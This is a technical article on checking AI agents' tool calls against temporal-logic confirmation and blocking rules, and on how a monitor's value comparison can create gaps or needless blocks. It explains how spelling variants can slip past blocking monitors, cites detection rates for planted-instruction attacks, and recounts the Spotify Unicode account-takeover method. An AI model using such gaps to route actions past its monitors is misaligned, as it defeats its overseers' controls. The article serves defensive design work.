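# Comparing confirmed and executed values in temporal rules for AI agents' tool calls

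## Rules that link a confirmed value to a later action

An AI agent is a language model whose text output can call tools, for example to send an email, delete a file or move money. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent proposes to pay 1500 euros to Nordwind GmbH, the user confirms, and a few steps later the agent calls the bank's payment tool. The company that runs the agent wants a guarantee that this call sends the confirmed amount to the confirmed payee.

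A separate program can use a one-line rule to check that a payment goes to the same payee that was confirmed. The hard part is deciding when the confirmation record and the payment record name the same payee, because they are written at different times and often by different software.

The agent pays by writing a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The usual notation is JSON, a plain-text format of named fields:

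```
{"name": "pay", "arguments": {"payee": "Nordwind GmbH", "amount": 1500}}
```

Software around the model parses this text, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. Each recorded step, with its name and argument values, is an event. The user's confirmation is also an event if something records it. A trace is the sequence of events in a run, in time order. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and checks whether a rule holds, preferably before the tool runs, so that the call can still be refused.

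Many companies already have such policies in writing and simply put them in the agent's instructions. Typical examples in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) are that money may go only to known counterparties and that destructive actions need the user's explicit confirmation. Leaving compliance to the model works badly. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 66.3% of the state-changing calls by an unguarded 26-billion-parameter agent broke the policy clauses that Yu and colleagues had encoded. With a rule-checking gate in front of the tools, the share fell to 2.6%.

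### The confirmation rule and the blocking rule

The rule for the payment is a confirmation rule: it permits an action on a value only if an earlier event confirmed that value. In logical notation it looks like this:

```
□ ∀p ∀a. ( pay(p, a) → ♦ confirmed(p, a) )
```

The box □ means "always", so what follows it must hold at every point of the trace. ∀ means "for all", and the variables p and a stand for argument values, here a payee and an amount. The expression pay(p, a) is true at a point of the trace where a payment event carries those two values. The arrow means "if … then", and the diamond ♦ means "once in the past". Together, the symbols mean that whenever the agent pays an amount a to a payee p, the user must have confirmed p and a at some point in the past. Logicians call such a rule temporal because it uses "always" and "once", and first-order because its variables range over values.

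A blocking rule does the opposite job. It forbids an action on a value if an earlier event blocked that value:

```
□ ∀p ∀a. ( pay(p, a) → ¬ ♦ blocked(p) )
```

The only new symbol is ¬, which means "not". The event blocked(p) doesn't include an amount, so a single blocking event rules out every later payment to p, whatever its size.

One property of the confirmation rule is easy to miss. Once the user has confirmed 1500 euros to Nordwind GmbH, "once in the past" stays true for the rest of the run, and the agent may make the same payment five times. Havelund, Peled and Ulus, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, deal with the same problem for files, where a program may close a file only if it opened that file earlier and has not closed it since. Their pattern carries over to payments:

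```
□ ∀p ∀a. ( pay(p, a) → ⊖ ( ¬pay(p, a) S confirmed(p, a) ) )
```

Here ⊖ means "at the previous step" and S means "since", so the condition is that, up to the previous step, no such payment has happened since the user's confirmation. Each confirmation now covers one payment, but p and a have to mean the same thing in three places instead of two.

### A shared variable is an equality test

None of these formulas contains an equals sign, but each of them depends on one. When p occurs both in pay(p, a) and in confirmed(p, a), the two events must carry the same value. Giving the confirmation its own variables, q and b, brings the test into the open:

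```
□ ∀p ∀a. ( pay(p, a) → ♦ ∃q ∃b. ( confirmed(q, b) ∧ q = p ∧ b = a ) )
```

The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". This formula is equivalent to the first confirmation rule, but it makes explicit that the rule's protection depends entirely on q = p and b = a. In logic, two values are equal if they are the same element of the domain. If the trace holds strings, the elements are strings, and "Nordwind GmbH" and "Nordwind" are different strings, so the two are not equal.

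To evaluate the test, a monitor has to remember. At the moment of the payment the confirmation is long past, so the monitor must have stored its values when it occurred. For the first confirmation rule, a table of confirmed pairs is enough:

| Step | Event | Confirmed pairs in store | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirmed("Nordwind GmbH", 1500) | ("Nordwind GmbH", 1500) | nothing to judge |
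| 2 | pay("Nordwind GmbH", 1500) | unchanged | pair found, payment allowed |
| 3 | pay("Nordwind GmbH", 1800) | unchanged | pair not found, violation |
| 4 | pay("Nordwind", 1500) | unchanged | pair not found, violation |

The rule is meant for cases like step 3. Step 4 may well be a legitimate payment to the right company under a shorter name, but the lookup returns the same result for both steps. For a blocking rule, the monitor keeps a table of blocked payees and reverses how it interprets the lookup, so a hit is a violation and a miss lets the payment through.

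### What existing monitors compare

Researchers built monitors for rules of this kind well before language-model agents existed, and their manuals and papers are fairly explicit about values. MonPoly, for example, checks event logs against first-order temporal rules with time limits. The user supplies a signature file that lists every event name with the types of its arguments, which can be string, integer or float (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*). A line such as `withdraw(string,int)` fixes in advance that the first argument is text and the second is a whole number.

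MonPoly then searches for violations by evaluating the negation of the rule. It keeps intermediate results in finite tables and updates them as the log advances. For the payment rule, this means taking the current payments, removing every pair that is in the table of past confirmations, and reporting the rest.

Whether a monitor detects a violation can depend on the exact spelling of a name. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a rule limits each user's withdrawals to 10,000 dollars within 30 days. In the sample log, Alice withdraws 6,000 on day 10 and another 6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports a violation with a total of 12,000. If the name in the second entry were "alice" instead, MonPoly would report no violation, because the rule groups withdrawals by user and the two spellings would count as two users with 6,000 each.

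DejaVu, the monitor that Havelund and colleagues present, replaces each value with a number. It keeps a list of the values seen so far for each type and uses a hash table to check quickly whether a value is already there. It numbers new values in binary in order of appearance, so in their example "ab" becomes 00, "de" becomes 01, "af" becomes 10 and "fg" becomes 11. From then on the algorithm works only on these numbers, which it combines in binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing sets of bit strings. DejaVu therefore compares the content of values only during the hash table lookup. If "Nordwind GmbH" is 00 and "Nordwind" is 01, the algorithm treats them as different values, however similar their spelling. Every variable also belongs to one domain, such as strings or integers, so the text "1500" and the number 1500 are never compared.

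The encoding also makes negation fast to compute. DejaVu obtains the complement of a set by swapping the two end points of its diagram, and the complement includes all the values that have not yet appeared. This is logically correct and useful, but it is a drawback for a blocking rule, because a spelling of a payee's name that has not yet appeared counts as unblocked.

*TP-DejaVu*, a later extension of the tool, suggests a remedy. It splits the work into two phases. The first does arithmetic and comparisons on the most recent events and passes modified events to the second, which relates events that are far apart. The first phase was designed for arithmetic, but a step that rewrites "1.500,00 €" as 1500 could run at the same point, before the temporal rule is checked.

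A third family of monitors, including JavaMOP, runs inside a program and tracks its objects. Havelund and colleagues describe the method as trace slicing, in which the tool maps each binding of the variables to its own small state machine. For the payment, the tool would have one machine for Nordwind GmbH and 1500, which starts as "unconfirmed" and moves to "confirmed". The tool compares the values when it determines which machine should receive an event.

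Java has two ways to compare values at that point. Applied to objects, the operator == tests identity, meaning whether two references lead to the same object in memory. The method equals tests whatever the object's class defines as equality, which for strings is the content. Identity is the right test for many classic properties of programs. For example, changing one list does no harm to a loop running over another, even if both lists are empty and so have equal content. Identity is the wrong test for tool calls, because a parser normally creates a new string object each time it reads "Nordwind GmbH". The confirmed payee and the paid payee would then never match, even if the agent copied the name exactly. Developers who want to reuse such a monitor for agents should first check which test it applies.

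### How agent systems state the link

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) write agent rules directly in MonPoly's logic and replay recorded agent runs through MonPoly. Their most general rules link an approval to an action only by the run number. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool that confirms a deletion, and deletes. The monitor receives approval(395) followed by destructive(395), where 395 is the run number, and the rule holds. The monitor would receive the same two events if the user had approved deleting one entry and the agent had deleted another.

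A narrower rule flags a transfer to a payee p unless p appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. Kekatos and colleagues also want to tie each approval to the exact payee and amount, as in the confirmation rule at the beginning of this section. That part is still a proposal because their recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

Agent-C is a system that enforces temporal rules while the model is still writing its tool call. In its rule language, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, define, the equality test stands in plain sight. Their first example requires an agent to open a file before reading it:

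```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

The rule applies to each call of read for which the second entry holds, which is every call because that entry is True. For each of these, an earlier call of open must satisfy the last entry, f1 == f2. Before a proposed call runs, Agent-C appends it to the trace, translates the trace and the rule into first-order logic, and uses a solver to check whether any compliant continuation remains. If none does, the model has to produce a different call.

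Kamath and colleagues use the same form for real confirmations. They give the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, that only records the user's approval in the trace. A rule for a shop's customer service allows the agent to cancel order o1 only after an action_confirmed event that names the cancellation tool and an order o2, with o2 == o1. The cancellation tool also takes a reason, and the rule accepts any reason. This is probably a sensible choice by the rule's author, but it means the user's approval covers the order and not the reason on file.

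Agent-C's values are integers, real numbers and strings, and a simple check makes sure that each argument has the type its tool expects. Two strings are equal under == only if their characters are identical. Order numbers in this benchmark begin with a hash sign, as in #W8855135. If the agent records a confirmation for W8855135 and then tries to cancel #W8855135, the test fails and Agent-C refuses the cancellation. The agent fills in both calls, so it will perhaps use the same notation most of the time. For the same reason, the "confirmed" value is the agent's own transcription of what the user approved.

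A rule can also use a looser test than equality. Agent-C's refund rule accepts a payment method if it is the one the customer originally used or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". The shop's policy refers to an existing gift card in the user's own account, but the text search by itself accepts anyone's gift card.

Kamath and colleagues report that their agents conformed to the rules in 100% of runs with every model they tested, and they prove that a call that passes the check keeps the trace compliant. This is a strong result for the rule as written, which compares values with ==. The proof does not cover whether == matches what the shop counts as the same order or payment method.

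*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns written company procedures into checks on an agent's tool calls, has rules with a similar structure. One example is a business travel manual in which the agent must check the distance of a route before it books a train or a flight. The events carry an origin x and a destination y, as in checked_distance(x, y), and MENTOR tracks each pair separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The manual also says that once a check has returned less than 500 km for a route, the agent may not book a flight on it. Anand and colleagues point out that without the binding to x and y, one short route would prevent the agent from booking flights on any route.

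An agent might check the distance to "Montreal" and then try to book a trip to "Montréal". MENTOR compares the keys that identify a route after converting them to strings, trimming surrounding whitespace and ignoring case. "MONTREAL" therefore matches "Montreal", but "Montréal" does not, because none of these steps removes the accent. MENTOR treats the booking as one for an unchecked route and blocks it. The harm is small in this case because MENTOR's feedback includes the missing step, so the agent checks the distance again under the new spelling and then books.

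The prohibition on short flights can fail on its own when the spelling changes. Suppose the check for "Montreal" returned less than 500 km. No short distance is on record for "Montréal", so the prohibition alone would allow a flight booked under that spelling. However, the other rule requires the agent to check the distance to "Montréal" first. If the tool recognizes both spellings, that check returns the same short distance and the prohibition blocks the flight. A blocking rule without a second rule like this lacks that protection. If the user blocks a payee under one spelling and the agent pays under another, the payment goes through because no rule requires a new check.

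Each condition in a MENTOR rule must also compare the call's origin and destination with x and y, separately from the key comparison. The two comparisons should agree. If the key ignores capitals and the condition does not, a booking from "toronto" matches the right route in the record but then fails the condition.

### False matches and false mismatches

Intended sameness is the relation that a rule's writer has in mind when using p twice. Usually it means that the tool would act on the same object in the same way. The match relation is the test that the monitor actually applies, such as character equality, MENTOR's case-insensitive comparison or a search for "gift_card". The monitor makes a false match when it treats two values as the same but they differ under intended sameness, and a false mismatch when it treats two values as different but they are the same under intended sameness.

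A false mismatch can occur when the same payment amount appears in two formats. For example, the user confirms the number 1500, and the agent calls the tool with the text "1.500,00 €". The bank would execute exactly the payment the user wanted, but the monitor compares a number with a string, finds no matching confirmation and blocks the payment.

A gate can also refuse a legitimate action because its rule is too narrow for the task. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that lets an agent pay only accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file. The account number appeared only in the file, so the gate refused the legitimate payment. The comparison was correct because the user had not named that account, and no change to the match relation would have helped.

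A false match often results from fixing a false mismatch. Suppose that, to fix step 4 of the table above, the payment to "Nordwind", the monitor now drops legal forms such as GmbH and AG before it compares names. "Nordwind" then matches "Nordwind GmbH", and the honest payment goes through. But the monitor also allows a payment of 1500 euros to Nordwind AG, a different company that the user has never heard of, with a different bank account.

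## Deciding what counts as the same value

Treating Nordwind GmbH and Nordwind AG as the same payee is plainly an error, but many other cases have no obvious answer until the rule's author decides what "the same payee" should mean. Two values can count as the same because their text is identical, because the tool would act on the same object for both, or because the person who confirmed would have seen the same thing on the screen.

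### Two accounts for Alice

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Alice 200 euros. The address book holds two accounts under the name "Alice": her private account, which ends in 4417, and her business account, which ends in 0932. The private account is the default, so the banking app has picked it, but the confirmation window shows only "Pay €200 to Alice?". The user confirms. Here is how five possible payment calls compare with that confirmation:

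| Payee in the call | Account that gets the money | Same text | Same object | Same on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | 4417 | yes | yes | yes |
| "Alice", after the default has changed | 0932 | yes | no | yes |
| account 4417 | 4417 | no | yes | yes |
| account 0932 | 0932 | no | no | yes |
| account 4417, now labelled "Alice private" | 4417 | no | yes | no |

Comparing the text requires only the two strings, but it accepts the second call, which sends the money to the business account, and rejects the third, which sends it to the account the app was going to use.

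Comparing the objects gets both of these calls right, but it requires knowing which account "Alice" referred to when the user confirmed. The name alone doesn't contain that information, so the software has to look up the account when the user confirms and store it.

Comparing the values shown on screen stays closest to what the user agreed to, but it is a very loose test. The user never saw an account number, so the confirmation gives no basis for choosing account 4417 over 0932. Names that merely look alike would also pass, which is one reason Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, calls visual inspection unreliable for security decisions.

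For payments, "same value" should usually mean the same object, because the harm is money reaching the wrong account. But this test can't make up for a confirmation window that doesn't identify the account. In the third call, the money goes to 4417 because the app chose that account without the user's input. If the window instead shows "Alice, account ending in 4417", and none of her other accounts end in those digits, the user approves the same account that the tool pays.

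Some kinds of identifier are harder to compare than others. Thaler, writing for a committee that oversees Internet standards, distinguishes three classes. Software can compare "absolute" identifiers, such as IP addresses in binary form, byte by byte. "Definite" identifiers have one agreed comparison algorithm; for example, the "http" at the start of a web address is defined to match "HTTP". "Indefinite" identifiers, such as human names, have no agreed algorithm. If a confirmation records only "Alice", the monitor has to compare identifiers of the hardest class, even though the app had an account number available.

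Even a precise identifier can later refer to something else. Thaler describes a company that gives bob@example.com to one employee and, after he leaves, to another Bob, so the same address now identifies a different person. This will rarely matter within a single short run, but it matters for confirmations that a company keeps for months.

### Why a confirmation depends on the name

If "Alice" and "account 4417" stand for the same thing, it may seem safe to replace one with the other wherever it occurs. Logic has a rule for this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* writes in the following form, where φ(t) is any sentence that contains the name t:

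```
t1 = t2
φ(t1)
therefore φ(t2)
```

The philosopher Quine (1943), in *Notes on Existence and Necessity*, showed where the rule fails. Tully is another name for the Roman orator Cicero, so if Crassus heard Tully denounce Catiline, then Crassus heard Cicero denounce Catiline. But suppose Philip knows that Cicero denounced Catiline and doesn't know that Tully did, because he doesn't know that the two names belong to one man. The sentence "Philip is unaware that Tully denounced Catiline" is then true, but replacing "Tully" with "Cicero" makes it false. Philosophers call such contexts opaque, and Quine's list of them includes "believes that", "knows that" and "says that".

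A payment resembles what Crassus heard, since the bank credits the same account whichever of its holder's names the agent supplies. "The user confirmed a payment to x" is closer to "says that". Suppose the user does not know that Nordwind GmbH also runs a web shop called Polar Tools, which uses the same bank account. The user has had trouble with Polar Tools and has told the agent never to pay it. When a Nordwind invoice arrives, the user confirms the payment. The user has then confirmed a payment to Nordwind GmbH but, it seems, not one to Polar Tools.

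The user has not been inconsistent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois Lane can rationally believe that Superman is strong and Clark Kent is not, because she does not know that they are the same man. A monitor that compares text will let the Nordwind payment through, but one that compares accounts will find the same account both confirmed and blocked, and should then tell the user and ask again.

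The variable in the confirmation rule makes the difficulty worse. In ∀p ( … confirmed(p, a) ), the quantifier is outside the confirmation but binds a variable inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains why Quine thought this form incoherent for beliefs. Ralph sees a man sneaking around in a trench coat and believes that he is a spy. The man is Ortcutt, the town's mayor, and Ralph doesn't believe that the mayor is a spy. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy depends on how one describes Ortcutt, and a variable carries no description. Similarly, if p stands for an account, it doesn't record the name under which the user saw that account.

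Philosophers still disagree about whether two names for the same person are interchangeable after "believes that". On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Naive Russellianism, they are, however odd the result sounds. A developer can leave the dispute open, because `confirmed` is a technical term whose meaning the developer chooses. If p ranges over strings, confirmed("Alice") records a fact about a word on a screen, which avoids the puzzle but means that the rule compares text. If p ranges over accounts, the software should record confirmed(4417) only when the window identified that account to the user.

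Mixing the two is risky. A system might store the string "Alice" when the user confirms, then translate it into account number 4417 when the payment arrives. That translation replaces one name with another inside an opaque context, so it may be false that the user confirmed account 4417.

### What a canonicalizer does

Once the rule's author has decided what "the same" means, the monitor needs a procedure to check it. The usual one is a canonicalizer, a function c that maps each value to one chosen representative, its canonical form. The monitor then treats x and y as the same when c(x) = c(y). Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, begin with lists of numbers. To check whether two lists are the same set, one sorts both and compares the results. Sorting also works for the recipients of an email, since their order doesn't affect who receives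 it.

Fortnow and Grochow call the set of all pairs with c(x) = c(y) the kernel of c. It is always an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties:

- It is reflexive: c(x) = c(x), so x matches x.
- It is symmetric: if c(x) = c(y), then c(y) = c(x), so y matches x whenever x matches y.
- It is transitive: if c(x) = c(y) and c(y) = c(z), then c(x) = c(z), so x matches z whenever x matches y and y matches z.

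The proof assumes nothing about c except that it is a function, so it holds for badly designed canonicalizers too. It does assume that equality between canonical forms behaves normally. In most programming languages, NaN ("not a number"), which some conversions return for unreadable input, is not equal to itself, so an amount with that canonical form would not match a copy of itself.

An equivalence relation puts every value in exactly one group. Let x ≈ y mean that x and y are intended to count as the same value. The canonicalizer c merges too much if it produces a false match, where c(x) = c(y) but not x ≈ y, and too little if it produces a false mismatch, where x ≈ y but c(x) ≠ c(y). One function can do both. For example, dropping legal forms merges the two Nordwind companies but still separates "Nordwind" from "Nord-Wind".

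A step added to the end of a canonicalizer can merge more values, but it can't separate values that earlier steps merged. If c gives x and y the same form, then d(c(x)) = d(c(y)) for any function d, because d receives identical input. The steps that discard the most distinctions should therefore get the closest scrutiny.

Designers tend to worry more about merging too few values than too many. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that canonicalizes an agent's proposed actions before authorizing them. It gives the same form to a call with the environment "prod" and a call with the environment "production". The paper's formal conditions require that every action has exactly one canonical form, that equivalent actions have the same one, and that the function is deterministic. A function that maps every action to the word "action" would satisfy all three conditions and pass the paper's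 determinism test, which ended with a single hash for N = 10,000. Fatmi states the missing condition, that different actions receive different forms, only in a remark on an example.

The omission matters in practice. In Fatmi's sample trace, the email bodies "ok" and "ok" plus a trailing space have the same canonical form. Trimming the space is harmless in these emails but would be wrong for a password, where the space can determine whether a login works.

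### Why rounding cannot reproduce a tolerance

Some authors want a relation that no canonicalizer can provide. Suppose that amounts in euros come out of a currency conversion with small errors, and the author wants to treat two amounts as the same if they differ by at most 0.005, half a cent. Rounding to whole cents looks like an easy way to do this:

| Pair | Difference | Within 0.005? | Rounded to cents | Same after rounding? |
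|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.004 and 10.006 | 0.002 | yes | 10.00 and 10.01 | no |
| 10.006 and 10.014 | 0.008 | no | 10.01 and 10.01 | yes |

Rounding gets both pairs wrong. It treats the close amounts as different because the rounding boundary at 10.005 falls between them, and it treats the distant amounts as equal because no boundary does. Finer rounding only moves the boundaries, so it makes the same errors with other amounts.

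No canonicalizer c can reproduce the tolerance. For example, 10.000 and 10.004 are within the tolerance, and so are 10.004 and 10.008, but 10.000 and 10.008 are not. If c reproduced the tolerance, then c(10.000) = c(10.004) and c(10.004) = c(10.008). By transitivity, c(10.000) = c(10.008), so the monitor would wrongly match 10.000 and 10.008. A canonicalizer that merges every pair within the tolerance ends up merging all amounts, even 10 euros and 1,500 euros, which are connected by 372,500 steps of 0.004.

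A monitor can still apply a tolerance if it compares the two amounts directly. In the confirmation rule with separate variables, the condition |b − a| ≤ 0.005 replaces b = a. This makes the lookup slower, because a hash table finds only equal values and the monitor has to search the confirmed amounts for a near one. The monitor must also compare each payment with the amount the user confirmed, rather than with the last permitted payment. Otherwise 10.000 would permit 10.004, which would permit 10.008, and so on. Similarity scores for names work like a tolerance and have the same problem. Where the payment tool accepts only whole cents, plain equality is enough for amounts.

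### What to require of a canonicalizer

A canonicalizer should be deterministic, meaning that the same input must give the same output on every machine and at any time. Converting capitals to lower case can break this because, as Thaler notes, case-insensitive comparison can vary with a computer's language settings. Under Turkish rules, the capital I becomes a dotless ı, so "IRIS" and "iris" may match on one server and differ on another. A function that looks up the current default account for "Alice" is not deterministic either, because its output changes with the address book.

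The function c should also be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once: c(c(x)) = c(x). By the definition of matching, this is the same as requiring every value to match its own canonical form. Fortnow and Grochow include that requirement in their definition of a canonical form. Idempotence matters because values often pass through several programs, each of which may canonicalize them as a precaution.

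The music service Spotify learned this from an attack on its users' accounts, which it described some years later, in 2013. Spotify treated "BigBird" and "bigbird" as the same username by converting each name to a canonical form. Two users reported on the company's forum that they could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged one of them to prove it, and within minutes that user had added a playlist to the manager's account and changed its password.

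To take over the account "bigbird", an attacker registered the name ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, which consists of small raised capitals. The canonicalizer turned this into "BIGBIRD" on the first pass and into "bigbird" on the second:

| Step | Passes through the canonicalizer | Resulting name | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker registers | one | BIGBIRD | The name is free, so Spotify creates the account |
| Attacker asks for a password reset | one | BIGBIRD | The reset link goes to the attacker's email address |
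| Attacker uses the link | two | bigbird | The new password applies to the victim's account |

The attack worked because different steps used different numbers of canonicalization passes. A single pass kept the two accounts apart, and two passes at registration would have made Spotify refuse the attacker's name as taken. A confirmation rule could fail in the same way. If the confirmation service canonicalizes the payee and the monitor canonicalizes it again, a confirmation for ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ ends up as "bigbird" in the monitor's table. A payment to "bigbird", whom the user never confirmed, then matches that entry.

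Spotify first disabled registration, then reopened it only for names with c(x) = x. That rule was safe but excluded even "BigBird". The final fix applied the old function twice and rejected a name if the two results differed, which allowed "BigBird" again while still rejecting ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ.

Newer standards still need such a check. Saint-Andre and Blanchet (2017), in *PRECIS Framework*, define rules for comparing international usernames and similar strings, and warn that one pass is not necessarily idempotent. The rules change letters to lower case before replacing special character variants, and the replacement can produce new capitals. This fits what happened to the raised letters in Spotify's case. Saint-Andre and Blanchet recommend repeating the rules until the output no longer changes, and rejecting the string if three repetitions are not enough. Any output of this procedure is stable, so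 the whole procedure is idempotent.

The canonicalizer must also return a defined result or an explicit refusal for every possible input. Spotify's function came from the Twisted software library and followed a specification that covered only version 3.2 of Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters. That version did not include the raised capitals. The library originally raised an error for such input, correctly, but after an upgrade from Python 2.4 to Python 2.5 the function returned a wrong answer instead.

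A refusal must stop the action. It must not become an ordinary value such as an empty string, because two unreadable payees would then have the same canonical form and match. Fatmi's approach is similarly strict, and the action does not run if the system cannot reach a decision.

Spotify's upgrade also shows why the version must be fixed. Nobody had edited the canonicalizer, but its results changed because a library it depended on had changed. Saint-Andre and Blanchet point out that even converting wide East Asian digits to ordinary ones may give different results in different versions of Unicode. The version of a canonicalizer therefore includes the libraries and character tables it uses. Changing the canonicalizer later is difficult if only canonical forms are on record, and Spotify had them in several databases. A monitor that stores the original value and the version number with each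 canonical form can recompute both sides of a comparison after an upgrade.

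## How looser or stricter matching changes a rule's verdict

No canonicalizer for names or addresses is likely to get every pair right, so a developer has to choose which mistakes to risk. Ignoring capital letters, the mildest way to loosen a comparison of email addresses, lets more messages out under a confirmation rule because more addresses count as confirmed, but stops more under a blocking rule because more addresses count as blocked. One change to a shared comparison function can therefore make one rule safer and another less safe.

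To see why, it helps to write the comparison into the rules. Let M(x, y) mean that the monitor treats x and y as matching. For an agent that sends email, the confirmation rule becomes:

```
□ ∀x. ( send(x) → ♦ ∃y. ( confirmed(y) ∧ M(x, y) ) )
```

Whenever the agent sends a message to x, the user must have confirmed some y in the past, and x must match y. The blocking rule becomes:

```
□ ∀x. ( send(x) → ¬ ♦ ∃y. ( blocked(y) ∧ M(x, y) ) )
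```

The strictest M in common use is literal equality, which matches two values only if they have the same type and exactly the same content. A relation M′ is looser than M if it accepts every pair M accepts, and possibly more. Apart from the event name, the two rules differ only in the negation sign ¬, which reverses the effect of a looser M.

### Loosening moves the verdict in one direction

A formula is monotone in a predicate if adding entries to that predicate never makes a true formula false. *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs* (2022) illustrates this with graphs. "There is a triangle" stays true however many edges one adds, but "some edge is missing" becomes false once the graph is complete. A match relation is also a graph, with an edge between any two values that match.

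Counting negations usually shows whether a rule is monotone. *Model Theory of Monadic Predicate Logic with the Infinity Quantifier* (2018) defines an occurrence of M as positive if it stands under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. An arrow can add to the count, since "A → B" abbreviates "¬A ∨ B", where ∨ means "or", and so negates A but not B. M is to the right of the arrow in both rules, so the arrow adds no negation to it. M is therefore positive in the confirmation rule and negative in the blocking rule.

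Let M′ be looser than M, and keep the trace fixed. Two claims hold for every formula φ, at every step of the trace and for every choice of values for its variables:

- (a) If M occurs only positively in φ and φ is true with M, then φ is true with M′.
- (b) If M occurs only negatively in φ and φ is true with M′, then φ is true with M.

The proof is by induction on how the formula is built, and it uses the temporal operators as *Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois) defines them for MonPoly's logic. The two claims have to be proved together because negation turns one into the other.

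- **M(x, y)**: M is positive here, so only (a) applies, and M′ accepts every pair that M accepts.
- **Any other basic statement**, such as confirmed(y): it doesn't contain M, so its truth value stays the same.
- **¬φ**: Suppose M is only positive in ¬φ, and therefore only negative in φ. If ¬φ is true with M, then φ is false with M. By (b), φ can't be true with M′, because it would then be true with M as well. So ¬φ is true with M′, which proves (a). The same argument with M and M′ exchanged proves (b).
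- **φ ∨ ψ and ∃x. φ**: The part that was true stays true, and a value that made φ true still does.
- **φ S ψ**: "φ since ψ" requires some step j, now or earlier, at which ψ is true, with φ true at every step after j up to now. By the induction hypothesis, ψ and φ stay true at those steps, so the same j still works. "Until" works the same way toward the future.

The remaining signs are abbreviations. ♦φ is short for "true S φ", and ∧, ∀ and □ each expand into a formula with two negations around every part, which cancel out. This completes the proof. A looser match relation can only make the confirmation rule more permissive and the blocking rule more restrictive.

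Counting negations is a cautious test. Lyndon proved in 1959 that every monotone formula of first-order logic is equivalent to one in which the predicate occurs only positively. *Monotonicity versus positivity in modal logics* (Dvorkin, 2026) recounts that Ajtai and Gurevich showed this fails for finite structures, and a recorded trace is finite. Some rules may therefore be monotone although the count comes out mixed, but treating them as mixed does no harm.

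The effect also appears in recorded runs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, under two rules for bank transfers. The first flags any transfer without an earlier approval. The recordings contain no approvals, so this rule flags every transfer, as would a confirmation rule with an empty match relation. The second rule accepts a payee that appeared earlier in the account data. In 700 harmless banking runs, switching to the second rule removed the alarm from 75 and added none. The switch also reduced detection. In the runs of one model, GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks that raised an alarm fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

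### Gaps and needless blocks

A gap is an action that the intended rule forbids and the implemented rule lets through. A needless block is the opposite, an action that the intended rule permits and the implemented rule stops. Which of them a wrong comparison can cause depends on the form of the rule:

| | False match | False mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rule | Gap: a confirmation for Nordwind GmbH also permits a payment to Nordwind AG | Needless block: a confirmation for 1500 does not permit "1.500,00 €" |
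| Blocking rule | Needless block: a block on Nordwind AG also stops payments to Nordwind GmbH | Gap: a block on "Nordwind GmbH" does not stop a payment to "Nordwind" |

A false match widens an event, meaning that the event covers more values than the rule's author intended. The rule then permits too much if the event is a confirmation, or forbids too much if it is a block.

Internet forums have run into both errors with their ban lists. In *Email bans can be bypassed with sub-addressing and dots*, DeltaHF reports that the forum software XenForo let someone banned as example@gmail.com register again as example+alias@gmail.com or ex.ample@gmail.com. The registration emails arrived in the banned mailbox.

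The forum software Discourse compares email addresses loosely. According to the support thread *New signup with old email including + doesnt work in rest API*, it converts an address to lowercase, drops everything from a plus sign to the @, and removes dots from Gmail addresses before checking the blocklist. It also rejects any address within two single-character edits of a blocked one. This stops DeltaHF's two tricks, but it also blocks other people. In *Blocked Canonical Gmails*, a forum member doubts that joe98@ and joe99@ should count as the same address. They are one edit apart, so at the default setting a block on one also blocks the other.

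The same member asks what happens if sara.hanson@ misbehaves and sarah.anson@ gets caught. Both become "sarahanson" when the dots are removed. This is harmless on Gmail, where both spellings lead to one mailbox, but a mail host that distinguishes dots could give them to two people. The text comparison is the same in both cases, but whether the addresses should match depends on the mail host.

Developers hear about needless blocks sooner than about missed violations, because users complain when the monitor refuses a payment, but a payment to the wrong company may go unnoticed for weeks. These complaints push developers to loosen the comparison in a confirmation rule, which can let through payments to payees the user never confirmed. In a blocking rule, they push developers to tighten the comparison, and payments to blocked payees can then get through.

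### Confirmations that the user can revoke

Many permissions end when the user withdraws them. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can withdraw their consent to the use of their data at any time. Arfelt and colleagues express this as "not revoked since consented", with an exception for other legal grounds. The same form works for email, where the agent may send to x only if the user confirmed x and has not revoked x since:

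```
□ ∀x. ( send(x) → ( ¬∃z. ( revoked(z) ∧ M(x, z) )
                    S  ∃y. ( confirmed(y) ∧ M(x, y) ) ) )
```

M now occurs once positively, next to confirmed, and once negatively, next to revoked. Neither (a) nor (b) covers the whole rule, and loosening M can change the verdict in either direction. Two short traces show this:

| Step | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirmed(a.lee@corp.example) | confirmed(a.lee@corp.example) |
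| 2 | revoked(A.Lee@corp.example) | send(alee@corp.example) |
| 3 | send(a.lee@corp.example) | |

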